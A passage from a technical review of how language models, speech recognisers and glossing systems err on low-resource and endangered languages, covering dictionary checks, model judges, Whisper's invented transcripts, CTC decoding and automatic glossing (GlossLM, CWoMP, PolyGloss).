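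The two measures diverged sharply in Vietnamese, which the models already wrote well without help. Giving them the word list cut the share of absent words from 1.5% to 0.1%, but it also lowered the rating for paragraphs from 4.7 to 3.5. The speakers who rated the texts said that some of the dictionary's words were correct but rare, and that it lacked more familiar ones.

The count also treats every word missing from the dictionary as a model's mistake. The Javanese dictionary has over 65,000 words, yet it lacked a quarter of the words in the Javanese texts that models wrote without its help. Speakers rated the paragraphs 4.4 out of 5, so many of those words must have been acceptable Javanese. The dictionary mainly covers the Javanese of Yogyakarta, while the speaker the researchers consulted uses the Arekan dialect. This mismatch may also explain why ratings fell when the models received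 words from the dictionary.

A dictionary of 1,347 words must have many more gaps. Suppose, for illustration, that it covers 70% of the words in ordinary Hitu conversation. A flawless text would then have 30% of its words marked as absent, and a model could improve its score by avoiding words the compilers missed. Researchers could estimate this baseline by counting absent words in recordings or letters that speakers produced without consulting the dictionary. The study's own examples are unsuitable because their writers were told to use dictionary words where possible.

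A dictionary check can also count words from other languages as Hitu. It counted about 12% of the words in Claude's unaided answers, although the answers were apparently in English. This is probably because a few short English words are spelled like Hitu ones, and the refusals name the language. An Indonesian word could also be counted as Hitu if the dictionary lists it as a loanword.

Sinanta and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to extract the dictionary's Hitu and Acehnese entries from scanned pages. If it misread a word, the misread form would be counted as valid and the correct form would not.

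### A judge that overrated Hitu

Sinanta and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate the texts for fluency and compared its scores with the speakers'. A positive bias means the judge scored texts higher than the speakers did on average. The mean error is the average size of the differences, regardless of direction.

| Language | Bias | Mean error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | −0.04 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
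| Vietnamese | +0.40 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Javanese | +0.44 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Minangkabau | +0.60 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Acehnese | +0.58 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Hitu | +1.19 | 1.70 | 0.15 |

Speakers rated the Hitu texts about 2.3 on average, so the judge's average was about 3.5. On the rating scale, 2.3 is poor and 3.5 is between fair and good.

The judge scored texts 1.19 points too high on average, but subtracting 1.19 from every score wouldn't correct them. Its mean absolute error was larger, at 1.70, so it must have scored some texts too low, and its ranking had little to do with the speakers'. The two speakers agreed more closely with each other, though not fully, with a correlation of 0.49 for Hitu.

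The correlation for Indonesian was low for a different reason. Nearly all the Indonesian texts were excellent, so there was little difference in quality to rank, and the two speakers' rankings correlated with each other at only 0.24.

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found the same upward bias in a much larger language. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1,238 answers in Igbo, a major language of Nigeria, and its averages were above the human annotator's on every criterion. But the model judges that Arabov and Khaybullina tested on Bashkir gave the best texts much lower marks than speakers did, so a linguist can't assume whether a model's scores will be too high or too low in an untested language.

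### Hausa and Fongbe

Some researchers want to use generated text to build text collections for languages that have few. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) tried this with Hausa, which has some 80 million speakers in West Africa, and Fongbe, which has about two million in Benin. They sent 150 prompts per language to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini, the model that Arppe had asked for Cree verbs. The prompts asked for texts such as folktales, letters, dialogues and vocabulary lists.

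A language identifier labelled all of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa texts and 89% of Gemini's as Hausa. For Fongbe, the figures were 53% and 63%. The identifier mostly labelled the other texts as English, Yoruba or French.

The share recognised as Fongbe rose to 88% for GPT-4o Mini and 100% for Gemini when stricter prompts told the model to write only in Fongbe and to describe anything it had no word for, or gave it a list of words to use. Gemini's score is less impressive because its answers averaged 17 words and only a fifth of them reached the study's minimum length.

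No Fongbe speaker read any of the texts, so the study shows whether they resemble Fongbe, not whether they are correct. In Fongbe, tone marks distinguish words such as *kó* ("harvest"), *kò* ("build") and *kô* ("neck"). Nearly all of GPT-4o Mini's Fongbe texts contained tone marks, but the study counted only whether marks were present, so texts with the wrong marks would have counted too.

Unlike the word-by-word count for Hitu, the identifier may also reject a whole text because of a few French sentences, even if the rest is good Fongbe. Adjovi and colleagues acknowledge this and think many of the rejected texts contain valid Fongbe.

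Adjovi and colleagues counted 8,574 usable Fongbe words and 23,192 usable Hausa words that GPT-4o Mini produced for under ten cents. They counted text as usable if it was long enough and the language identifier labelled it correctly. They recommend that native speakers check the texts before anyone uses them, and this checking would cost far more than generating the texts.

### Stronger models

Sinanta and colleagues used each company's low-cost models and point out that larger models may already have learned more of these languages. Their preliminary tests suggest that the choice of model matters. Two freely available models wrote noticeably less fluent text, and the researchers dropped both. Published tests of stronger models mostly cover more widely spoken languages, or tasks other than writing.

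*The Invisible Gap* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and other models on Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters. On an automatic measure of similarity, Claude scored 0.786 and GPT 0.790, practically a tie. Native speakers rated GPT higher, at 10.7 points out of 12 against Claude's 9.3, mainly because its wording was more natural and better suited to conversation. Both marks are good, but these languages have tens or hundreds of millions of speakers. Even so, one rater called a Kannada reply from GPT-5.5 "almost English". The speakers read only 72 replies, too few for a firm ranking.

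Models can differ greatly in how well they handle languages with less text. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) passed texts through a series of languages and graded the text that came back. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 on African and South American languages with few resources, while the next-best model scored 43.7. Gemini averaged 91.0 on well-resourced languages. A linguist who tries one model and then gives up on it or trusts it may draw the wrong conclusion about the others. As in other back-translation tests, a model can undo its own mistakes on the way back.

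Strong models also have trouble understanding rare languages. *BYOL* (2026) tested GPT-5 and two older OpenAI models on general-knowledge questions in English and in Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada. Accuracy fell by more than 50% in Inuktitut. Translating the questions into English first with a specialised system recovered part of the loss, so some of the errors came from failure to understand the questions rather than lack of knowledge.

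A stronger model can still invent words, even when given a complete vocabulary. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* gave GPT-5 the full grammars and word lists of small artificial languages. Because the lists were complete, the researchers could identify every invented word with certainty, which is impossible with a 1,347-word dictionary of Hitu. GPT-5 sometimes wrote words that belonged to neither language, particularly when the test involved an unfamiliar script or spelling. More often, it left source words untranslated, skipped words, or chose a real word with the wrong meaning, as with the beaver in the Cree book.

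## Errors in automatic transcription

A speech recognition model works from a recording, so it should be less likely to make up text than a chatbot asked to list Cree verbs. How likely it is to do so depends partly on its design. Most current systems use one of two designs, which tend to produce different kinds of errors.

### Labelling short stretches of sound

Both designs start with an encoder, a network that converts sound into lists of numbers. Many projects on endangered languages use wav2vec 2.0, an encoder that produces a new list every 20 milliseconds. It learns mostly from untranscribed speech. Training hides parts of a recording, and the encoder has to pick what belongs in each gap from a set of alternatives.

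In the first design, called CTC (connectionist temporal classification), a final layer gives each 20-millisecond step a letter or a blank. Software then merges repeated letters and deletes the blanks. Take *nau*, "what", in Ikema, a language with about 1,300 speakers in Japan's Miyako Islands. In an invented example, the labels might be

n n – a a a u u → n – a u → nau

A double letter appears in the transcription only if the model outputs a blank between the two letters. To transcribe Ikema *vvaa*, "you", the model must output a series such as v – v a – a. Without the blanks, the transcription is *va*. In a language that writes long sounds with double letters, a single wrong label can therefore shorten a vowel.

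If x is the recording and l₁ to l_T are the labels, then

P(labels | x) = P(l₁ | x) × P(l₂ | x) × … × P(l_T | x)

A CTC model predicts each letter only from the sound, including the surrounding sound, whereas a translation model also uses the text it has produced so far. The CTC model therefore has only a weak tendency towards familiar words, and its mistakes are often rough spellings of what the speaker said.

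*Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a Meta system for more than 1,600 languages, gives a German example. A CTC model with no German in its training data transcribed *was kommt als nächstes* ("what comes next") as *vas comt als nekstes*. Three of the four words are wrong, but anyone who knows German can work out the original.

### Writing text while consulting the sound

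Whisper, the OpenAI model that the Nasal team adapted, follows the second design. Its encoder converts up to 30 seconds of sound into numbers. A language model called the decoder then uses these numbers to write the transcript piece by piece, until it selects an end-of-text marker.

This design does not tie each word to a particular moment in the recording, so the decoder can skip a passage, repeat a phrase many times or add a sentence. Where the recording gives little evidence, the decoder relies mainly on the preceding text, as in translation, and can produce a fluent sentence that nobody said. A CTC model is more likely to produce blanks or stray letters there.

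*Benchmarking and Domain Adaptation of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for Adolescent Health* (2026) compared CTC models fine-tuned on Ghanaian languages, which means they were given extra training on a small set of recordings, with Gemma 4, a general model from Google that writes text piece by piece. The CTC models had word error rates of 54% to 75% on Bible recordings, and Gemma's was close to theirs without the extra training. However, the CTC models had clearly lower character error rates. Gemma thus got about as many words right, but its wrong words were further from the correct ones. A linguist can often work out the intended word from a small error in the transcript, but not when the model has written a different word.

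The contrast is only a tendency. Meta also built a version of its system that writes text piece by piece. With no German in its training, it produced *vas komt als nekstes*, almost the same misspelling. Whisper can produce approximations too. *WARDEN* (2026) adapted it to Wardaman, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia, using about six hours of recordings from Francesca Merlan's fieldwork. One sentence came out as follows:

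| Version | Transcript |
|---|---|
| Correct | gurruyawan nyangandiya danani yiguyu wurrugu |
| Before fine-tuning | kureyawan nangantia nebani ikuyo buruku |
| After fine-tuning | gurruyawan nyangandiya nanani yiguyu wurrugu |

For another recording, the model without fine-tuning wrote *ango* and then *jili* six times, which is obviously wrong. The fine-tuned transcript has one wrong letter in 40, but a reader who doesn't know Wardaman can't tell that *nanani* is the word to check.

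### Adding a separate language model

Researchers can give a CTC system some knowledge of likely words by adding a language model trained on transcripts. The software keeps several candidate transcripts and chooses the one with the highest score:

score = log P(text | sound) + α × LM(text) + β

LM(text) is the language model's score for the candidate, α sets its weight, and β adjusts the length of the output. Li and Niehues (*The 1st Workshop on Language Models for Underserved Communities*, 2025) tested this scoring method on five languages. Their simpler language models were n-gram models, which rely on counts of short sequences of words, word parts or letters. The last column gives the result for the best of these three units.

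| Language | Training speech | Test words not seen in training | Word error rate, no language model | Word error rate, best n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khinalug | 2.1 hours | 25% | 42.2% | 34.2% |
| Kichwa | 3.1 hours | 27% | 17.7% | 14.4% |
| Mboshi | 3.9 hours | 17% | 31.4% | 25.3% |
| Japhug | 27.7 hours | 5% | 26.5% | 21.3% |
| Bemba | 116.3 hours | 7% | 40.0% | 34.8% |

The language model helped in all five, but only with the right settings. When Li and Niehues used the settings for Kichwa on Japhug, the error rate rose to 30.5%, higher than without a language model.

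A Kichwa speaker said *juzgadomanta*, which contains the Spanish loanword for "court". From the sound alone, the system wrote *husgadomanta*, and the n-gram model restored the correct spelling. A neural language model of the same type as GPT-2 led the system to write *huskadomanta*, because it assigned that form a higher probability than the real word. Neural language models usually predict text better than n-gram models, and did so here, but they gave better transcripts only in Japhug.

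A lower word error rate doesn't show what kinds of errors remain. A language model based on whole words gives low scores to words missing from its training transcripts, so it can replace a correctly transcribed rare word or dialect form with a common one. This is a particular risk in Khinalug, where a quarter of the test words were missing from the training transcripts. In a CTC system, a linguist can set α, the language model's weight, to zero and get a transcription based on the sound alone. Whisper has no such setting, because its decoder processes the sound and predicts likely text together.

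### Whisper on audio without speech

The best-known study of invented transcripts is by Koenecke and colleagues (2024). They used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection that includes people with aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, such as those that described violence or implied a false authority. Inventions were more common for speakers who paused longer. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) summarises these results and adds newer measurements.

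Zolkepli tested a later version, Whisper large-v3, on clips with no speech, for which the correct transcript is empty. The model wrote words for 62% of clips of room tone, 90% of clips of other non-speech sound and 97% of music clips. If a lone full stop also counts as output, the figure is 100% for all three, so published rates for the same model depend heavily on what researchers count.

The text that transcription models invent is often a stock phrase, such as "thank you for watching" or its Malay equivalent. These phrases probably come from video subtitles in the training data. A linguist would notice such a phrase in the middle of a folk tale, and software can delete it using a list of known phrases. But this software can't catch an invented sentence that fits the story, and it may delete a phrase that someone really said.

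One way researchers have reduced these errors is by fine-tuning the model on noise paired with empty transcripts. On its own, this can teach a model to write less even when someone is speaking. A Malay version of Whisper that had this training wrote words for only 17% of room-tone clips, but it recovered only 41% of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original large-v3. Zolkepli therefore added recordings of Whisper's stock phrases spoken aloud, so that the model also had examples where those phrases were correct. Adding these recordings lowered the share of speechless clips that received words in 31 of 33 paired comparisons, and raised the share of spoken phrases recovered in 32.

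The other method leaves the model as it is and alters the numbers it computes while running. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, collected the decoder's internal states for noise clips that led to invented text and for noise clips that correctly led to none. They then found the main directions in which the two groups differ. For a single direction b of length 1, the method replaces an internal state h with

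h′ = h − α(h · b)b

With α = 1, this removes the entire component of h along b. To protect real speech, the software makes this change only when Whisper's estimated probability that the clip contains no speech is above a threshold. Aparin, Popov and colleagues altered the encoder's states instead in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026).

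The table gives results for Whisper large-v3. The percentages are the share of speechless clips for which the model still produced a transcript.

| Study | Method | Before | After | Cost on real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli | Fine-tuning | 99.9% | 47.8% | Average character error rate in 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Altering decoder states | 44.3% | 8.4% | English word error rate rose from 4.0% to 5.3% on development data |
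| Aparin and colleagues | Altering encoder states | 86.9% | 27.3% | Small rise in word error rate |

The studies used different clips and counted output differently, so the rows don't show which method is best. Zolkepli's clips were especially hard because they came from audio on which a model had already failed. Zolkepli's best model also invented text for only 2.4% of clips of plain room tone. Lost accuracy in other languages matters more for documentation, because a fix that looks harmless in English can make transcripts worse elsewhere.

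### Invented words in real speech

Most of what linguists transcribe from field recordings is speech, where a transcription model's inventions are harder to tell from ordinary mistakes than they are in pauses or background noise. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) describes "this guy" for "the sky" as a mishearing, since the two phrases sound nearly the same. Inventions and mishearings can both produce a plausible transcript, but only a mishearing preserves a clue to the original words.

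*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements of Whisper's transcripts of company earnings calls. The annotators had marked 858 of 3,611 transcripts, or 24%, as containing a hallucination. This rate is far above Koenecke's 1%, partly because it includes single inserted words as well as whole phrases.

The researchers then tested automatic detectors and scored them by F1, which combines the share of hallucinations found with the share of alarms that were correct. One detector scored 63% when it could compare Whisper's text with a correct transcript and 38% when it could not. Gemini, a chatbot, scored 59% with the correct transcript and 33% without it. A detector that used Whisper's internal states needed no correct transcript and scored 62% on the test set. It found two thirds of the hallucinations, and 58% of its alarms were correct.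 Almost all the hallucinations that every method missed were single short words such as "was".

Recording conditions also affect transcription errors. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (2025) counted looping separately from other errors. For a smaller version of Whisper, it classified 0.1% of transcripts of English audiobooks as looping, but 18.5% of transcripts of Supreme Court recordings. Conversations recorded outdoors in a village differ from audiobooks even more than court recordings do.

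Nearly all of this evidence comes from English and other well-resourced languages, or from recordings of silence and noise. It shows that Whisper can invent text, but does not measure how often this happens in a rare language. The detectors that use a model's internal states also need examples labelled by people who know the language.

Whisper does much worse in languages with less training data, even widely spoken ones. In Bambara, a major language of Mali, the versions tested in *Where Are We At with Automatic Speech Recognition for the Bambara Language?* (2026) had word error rates between 107% and 123%. A rate of 123% means at least 23 extra words for every 100 in the correct transcript, although some may come from splitting one word in two. In Pashto, which has 60 to 80 million native speakers, *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) found that no version of Whisper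 wrote more than 0.8% of its transcripts in Pashto script. Pashto speakers would notice the wrong script at once, unlike a wrong word in the right script.

### Endangered languages with a few hours of speech

Linguists who use speech recognition in documentation usually fine-tune a model on recordings they have already transcribed. Even half an hour of recordings can help with an easy task. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) used 32 minutes of Baniwa, an Amazonian language, and reached a character error rate below 8% and a word error rate of 37.5%. The recordings were single words and short utterances, averaging about 1.4 seconds, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model would transcribe conversation.

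*Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang, 2026) describes CTC models for Ikema trained on a 6.3-hour corpus, mostly of one man speaking. The best model had a character error rate of 14.8% and a word error rate of 65%. Some of these may not be real errors. The researchers asked two people to transcribe a new recording; one had 19 years' experience of Ikema and the other less than a year. Their transcriptions of one phrase, "if they come here and get together, well", differ from each other and from the model's.

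| Transcriber | Transcript |
|---|---|
| Experienced linguist | umatti ugunaaitigaa Nmeera |
| Learner | uma tti ugunaaitigaa Nme ira |
| Model | uma tiugunaitaaNmyara |

The model wrongly ran words together. But speakers often shorten the ending *-tigaa* to *-taa*, and they pronounce the filler *Nme* as *Nmya*, so the model's spelling reflects how the phrase sounded, while both human transcribers wrote fuller forms. Over the whole recording, the two human transcripts differed by 17% of characters. The model's output differed from theirs by 25% and 30%, or by 20% when the researchers ignored minor spelling differences.

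Taguchi and colleagues chose CTC partly because it should preserve hesitations and spoken variants. A decoder that has learned typical text may leave out "um" or replace a shortened ending with the full one, as native speakers who help with transcription often do. The transcript would read better but misrepresent how people talk. This expectation is based on the models' design, because the study didn't train a model like Whisper on the same recordings for comparison. The experienced linguist also often left out hesitations and repetitions.

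The Ikema corpus also has a tag for speech that its annotators couldn't understand. The researchers removed all tags before training, so the model can't mark a passage as unclear and produces letters for mumbled words just as it does for clear ones.

*Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (Liang and Levow, 2025) compared two CTC models trained on 10, 30, 60 and 120 minutes of field recordings in each of five languages. MMS, which Meta had already trained to transcribe over 1,000 languages, did better with less than an hour of speech. XLS-R, a smaller model, caught up when given more, and gains for both levelled off after about an hour. With only ten minutes of Cicipu, a Nigerian language whose spelling uses 93 different characters, both models got nearly every character wrong. Some test speakers were probably also in the training data, so results for a new speaker could be worse.

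Liang and Levow also looked at errors in tone, nasal vowels and the length of sounds. Their paper gives conflicting error rates. For Cicipu tone, the table gives 20–22% and the text 30% or more. For vowel length in Mocho', a Mayan language of Mexico, the table gives about 15% and the text 35–38%. Either way, the models often got these features wrong. In Cicipu, about half of the tone errors were wrong marks and a third were missing marks. Missing marks made up 70% of the errors in marking nasal vowels.

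A missing tone mark is easy to overlook because the rest of the word is intact. It can also turn the word into a different one. The Fongbe words for "harvest" and "build", for example, differ only in tone. If a model drops tone marks consistently, someone who later studies its transcripts could conclude that the language uses tone less than it does.

*Linguistically Informed Tokenization Improves ASR for Underresourced Languages* (2025) describes how a linguist corrected four minutes of automatic transcript in Yan-nhangu, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia that the linguist knew well but not fluently. The mistakes included wrong letters and misplaced word breaks. In two cases, the model had correctly left out a vowel that the speaker didn't pronounce but that the standard spelling requires. In three other cases, the linguist thought that both the model's word and the one in an earlier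 human transcript could match the recording.

There is less direct evidence on models that write text piece by piece. *Hard to Be Heard* (2026) tested both these models and CTC models on Archi and Rutul, two languages of the Caucasus. Without fine-tuning, the models' word error rates were close to random. After fine-tuning, Whisper, which writes text piece by piece, gave the best results for Archi, so the design more prone to inventing text can still make fewer errors overall. Larger general models that accept audio did worse than CTC models even after fine-tuning.

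The choice of training recordings may also matter. *Easper* (2026), which presents a tool for fine-tuning models without an engineer's help, notes that linguists have no tested guidance on whether to start with the cleanest recordings or those with the most varied vocabulary.

### Omnilingual ASR

Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recognition system had supported before. Meta trained the largest encoder on 4.3 million hours of untranscribed speech, and users can combine it with either a CTC layer or a decoder that generates text.

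Meta's own tests show a wide gap between languages with more data and those with less. The table gives results for the largest model with a decoder.

| Transcribed speech in training | Languages | Languages with a character error rate below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 |

In the last group, the average character error rate was 18%, but rates varied widely even between languages with similar amounts of speech. The rate was 1.3% for Puno Quechua, with just under ten hours of speech, and 39% for Eloyi, a Nigerian language, with nearly eight. Fine-tuning a smaller CTC model on Eloyi alone cut its error rate to 29%.

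The type of recording explains some of the differences. Much of the data covering the most languages consists of religious texts read aloud by a few speakers. Meta paid speakers of several hundred languages to record more natural speech. For 13 languages that already had other data, a model trained without these recordings got 39% of characters wrong on natural speech, compared with 11.5% for a model trained with them. A low error rate on Bible readings is therefore a poor predictor of how well a system will transcribe conversation.

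Omnilingual ASR has a version for languages outside its training data, which takes a few recordings with their transcripts as examples. Keren and colleagues tested it on 32 languages they had left out of training. Without examples, the average character error rate was 26% for the CTC model and 31% for the model with a decoder. With ten examples, the rate fell to 14%. In the German sentence quoted earlier, the model with examples no longer made the errors *vas* and *nekstes*, but it still wrote *komt* for *kommt*.

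The improvement is striking, but half of the 32 languages were well-resourced, and German has close relatives among the languages that remained in training. The examples also came from the same collections as the test recordings. A language with no close relatives, recorded in a noisy kitchen, would probably gain less. In another test, with English left out of training, the model still transcribed "via various programmes" as "wia waries programs" when given five randomly chosen examples.

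Independent tests confirm that Omnilingual improves on Whisper. In *BuzzASR* (2026), the largest Omnilingual model had an error rate of 31% in Maltese and 32% in Luo, a language of East Africa, against 79% and 93% for Whisper. A model trained only on Maltese had an error rate of 11%, but the best model trained only on Luo had an error rate of 77%.

*WaxalNet* (2026) tested models on spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. The largest Omnilingual model got 52% of words wrong on average before fine-tuning on similar recordings, and a fine-tuned version got 31.5% wrong. The Omnilingual model was no better than Meta's older MMS on the 16 languages that both covered. These figures count words, so they don't contradict Meta's lower character error rates. At a 52% error rate, a transcriber would have to correct about every second word. Most of the languages in these outside tests have far more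 speakers and recordings than Ikema or Wardaman.

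## Errors in word-by-word grammatical analysis

A perfect transcript can still receive a wrong gloss, because glossing requires knowledge of the language that the recording doesn't supply. An automatic glossing system takes a transcribed sentence, usually with its translation, and produces the gloss line. Some systems also need a linguist to mark the morpheme boundaries. Marking them makes glossing much easier, but linguists seldom have texts with marked boundaries but no glosses, since they normally work out both together.

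Some systems write glosses as free text, so they can produce any word or label, while others choose from a fixed list of known morphemes. Both kinds of system make plausible errors, but of different types.

### Writing glosses as free text

Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) trained GlossLM, a free-text system, on about 250,000 glossed sentences from linguistics papers, books and fieldwork collections, covering nearly 1,800 languages. The model takes the name of the language, the transcript and any translation as input, then generates the gloss line one byte (roughly one letter) at a time. Researchers can fine-tune it for a particular language on sentences that a linguist has already glossed.

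The training data is spread very unevenly across languages. Arapaho, a language of the western United States, makes up about a fifth of it, while half of the languages have fewer than ten examples. The data also contains over 11,000 grammatical labels, some with several meanings. S, for instance, can stand for singular, subject or noun, depending on who wrote the gloss. A model trained on this mixture can easily write a label that makes sense in one project but not in another.

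Ginn and colleagues also found that the model sometimes copied words from the translation into its gloss when the linguist's gloss didn't contain them. This makes the gloss and the translation agree even when the analysis is wrong, so a reader can't safely use one to check the other.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Alper and colleagues' system, CWoMP, selects glosses from a list. Each entry pairs a piece of a word with its gloss, such as Tsez *agi* with "lick". A piece with two meanings has two entries, so Tsez *-n* appears once as a topic marker and once as "and".

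In the first stage of training, an encoder learns to convert every entry into a vector. It also converts each word, along with its sentence and translation, into a vector of the same kind. Training brings a word's vector closer to those of its own morphemes and moves it away from others. If S(w, m) is the cosine between the vectors of word w and morpheme m, training raises the value of

exp(S(w, m) / τ) / Σ exp(S(w, m′) / τ)

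for each morpheme m that belongs to the word. The sum covers all the morphemes m′ in the current batch of training examples, and τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. After training, the vector for *ragäλin*, the verb in the Tsez sentence about butter, should be close to those for *r-*, *agi*, *-a* and *-λin*.

In the second stage, a smaller network, the decoder, learns to choose the morphemes in the right order. It starts from the word's vector and produces a new vector, which the software compares with every entry in the list. For *ragäλin*, the best match should be *r-*, the class IV prefix. The decoder then uses that choice to find the next morpheme, and continues until it selects an end marker. The software keeps the five most promising sequences as it goes, so it can sometimes recover from an early mistake.

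CWoMP gives each morpheme exactly one gloss, chosen from a list. The list has no entry for "unknown", so a morpheme missing from it still gets the gloss of the best-matching entry. A much simpler program that Ginn and colleagues used for comparison gives each item its most frequent gloss and writes "???" for items it has never seen.

### Invented glosses and wrong substitutes

Alper and colleagues counted how many of GlossLM's glosses never appeared in the training data for the language. The table also gives the share of words each system glossed entirely correctly when given transcripts without morpheme boundaries. The last column gives CWoMP's results when its list also includes the morphemes of the test sentences.

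| Language | Training sentences | GlossLM's glosses absent from training | Words correct, GlossLM | Words correct, CWoMP | Words correct, CWoMP with extended list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 31 | 44.8% | 28% | 25% | 38% |
| Lezgi | 701 | 7.1% | 65% | 77% | 82% |
| Natugu | 791 | 5.3% | 79% | 82% | 86% |
| Nyangbo | 2,100 | 0.4% | 86% | 87% | 88% |
| Tsez | 3,558 | 1.0% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
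| Uspanteko | 9,774 | 4.0% | 81% | 75% | 80% |
| Arapaho | 39,501 | 4.5% | 82% | 84% | 88% |

The high figure for Gitksan, a language of British Columbia, isn't an error rate. On average, 45% of the morphemes in a Gitksan test sentence were missing from the training data, so even a perfect system would have to write many new glosses. (The size of the training set is also uncertain, since Ginn and colleagues list 74 Gitksan sentences from the same shared dataset.)

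Some of GlossLM's new glosses were correct, such as "police" in Gitksan and "rough" in Tsez. Both words were in the translation, and Gitksan has borrowed "police" from English. Others were wrong, such as "unable" in the gloss of a Tsez sentence meaning "'I can,' he answered". GlossLM also wrote PST.UW where the Tsez corpus uses PST.UNW, the label for past events that the speaker didn't witness. Alper and colleagues don't report what share of the new glosses were right.

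CWoMP can't produce "unable" or PST.UW because neither is on its Tsez list. The list also lacked "rough", and in a sentence about a husband who was "a rough man", CWoMP glossed the word as "living". A search for invented words or glosses would miss this error, as it would miss *amisk*, "time", in the Cree book, because "living" is a real gloss from the Tsez corpus.

The two systems' errors differ more clearly in a Gitksan sentence that means "They started measuring out the little settlement." The table shows the main part of the gloss for three words in the sentence.

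| Source of gloss | *sit'aa'mam* | *depdiithl* | *hlidaaxhl* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist | sit (with a causative prefix) | measure | circumference |
| GlossLM | start | measure | house |
| CWoMP | reach | accompany | work |
| CWoMP with extended list | DETR | QUOT.3SG | circumference |

GlossLM probably took "start" from the translation. It fits so well that a reader would have little reason to suspect that the linguist analysed the word as "cause to sit". CWoMP's "reach", "accompany" and "work" are further from the linguist's analysis, but comparing them with the translation shows that something is wrong. A fixed list therefore doesn't always make errors harder to spot. They are hardest to notice when the substitute happens to fit the sentence, as "living" does with "man".

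CWoMP also has trouble with variable spelling. In Uspanteko, a Mayan language of Guatemala, the word for "grandmother" is spelled *tiit'* in the training data and *tit'* in the test data. CWoMP treats the second spelling as an unknown morpheme. Alper and colleagues give such variation as the main reason CWoMP did worse than GlossLM in Uspanteko.

### Extending the list

A linguist can add entries to CWoMP's list without retraining the model. Alper and colleagues simulated this by adding every morpheme from the test sentences, with its correct gloss. CWoMP's gloss of the Tsez sentence then described the husband as "rough" instead of "living", and accuracy rose in all seven languages.

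In Gitksan, the new entries lowered the morpheme error rate by 13 percentage points to 54%, although missing morphemes had made up 45% of the average sentence. CWoMP still chose some wrong entries, such as a quotative marker instead of the root for "measure", which was in the extended list. The model had been trained on 31 sentences, too few for it to learn to match many words with the right entries.

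These results are an upper bound on what a linguist could achieve by extending the list, because the test supplied exactly the morphemes that the sentences needed, all correctly analysed. A linguist glossing new recordings doesn't know which morphemes are missing, and has to notice that "living" is wrong before adding "rough". Any mistake in a new entry could also be repeated in later sentences.

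### Predicting boundaries and glosses together

GlossLM doesn't show where it divides a word, so a linguist has to work out which label belongs to which piece. PolyGloss, the system in *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing*, puts the matching piece in parentheses after each label. The Tsez verb would come out as IV(r)-lick(agi)-Q(a)-QUOT(λin). PolyGloss was trained on about 340,000 examples from a collection covering 2,077 languages.

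In all nine test languages, the word pieces and glosses lined up perfectly. A wrong gloss can line up as well as a right one, so this result concerns only the format. In one Nyangbo example, training a single model to find boundaries and write glosses also made the glosses more accurate. That model glossed the first word as "greet" and a later noun as "dawadawa tree", while separate models for the two tasks gave "beverage" and "strength".

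PolyGloss's morpheme error rate averaged 23%, ranging from 7% in Tsez to 60% in Gitksan. Three small general-purpose models, each given ten similar glossed sentences as examples, averaged 56% to 84%. The largest had only eight billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's leading chatbots. The researchers left out commercial models partly because those models might have been trained on the test data. They also point out that language communities often don't want their data sent to outside companies.

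Alper and colleagues compared CWoMP with PolyGloss on the same data in seven languages. CWoMP, with its ordinary list, had a slightly lower error rate in three languages and a higher one in four. The systems differed by more than two percentage points only in Gitksan and Uspanteko, where PolyGloss did better. In the other five languages, using a fixed list changed the kind of errors more than their number.

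Across the test languages, PolyGloss made more glossing errors where its perplexity was higher, meaning that it predicted the correct output less well. The relationship was very close (r² = 0.95). The Bashkir study described earlier found that lower perplexity didn't go with better writing, but it compared different models in one language. Software could use PolyGloss's perplexity to hide its glosses in languages where it is likely to do badly, though a score for a whole language wouldn't show which individual glosses are wrong, such as the 7% in Tsez.

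### Correcting glosses with a general model

Another approach is to have a general language model correct a smaller system's draft. *Hybrid Neural-LLM Pipeline for Morphological Glossing in Endangered Language Documentation* (Liang, Mawkanuli and Levow, 2026) tested this on Jungar Tuvan, a Turkic variety spoken in Xinjiang, China. It used 760 glossed sentences for training and 135 for testing. A linguist had already marked the morpheme boundaries.

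A small network trained on these sentences glossed 47% of morphemes correctly. The researchers then gave its draft to four general language models, along with similar sentences from the training set, and told them the draft was a rough first attempt. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, raised accuracy to 70%. With the examples but no draft, it reached 66%, so the examples probably accounted for most of the gain.

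A breakdown of the results suggests that the corrections also introduced errors:

| Type of morpheme | Draft | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 48% | 68% |
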